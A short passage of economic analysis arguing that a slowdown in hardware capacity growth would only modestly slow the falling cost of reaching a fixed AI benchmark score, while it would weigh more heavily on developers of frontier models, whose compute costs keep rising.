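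A hardware slowdown would matter fairly little to someone who wants a fixed benchmark score. If capacity growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and Wright's law held, hardware price-performance would improve by 19% a year instead of 49%. All else equal, Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score would become about tenfold. The slowdown would affect companies that develop or run the most advanced models much more, because they keep using more computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper.
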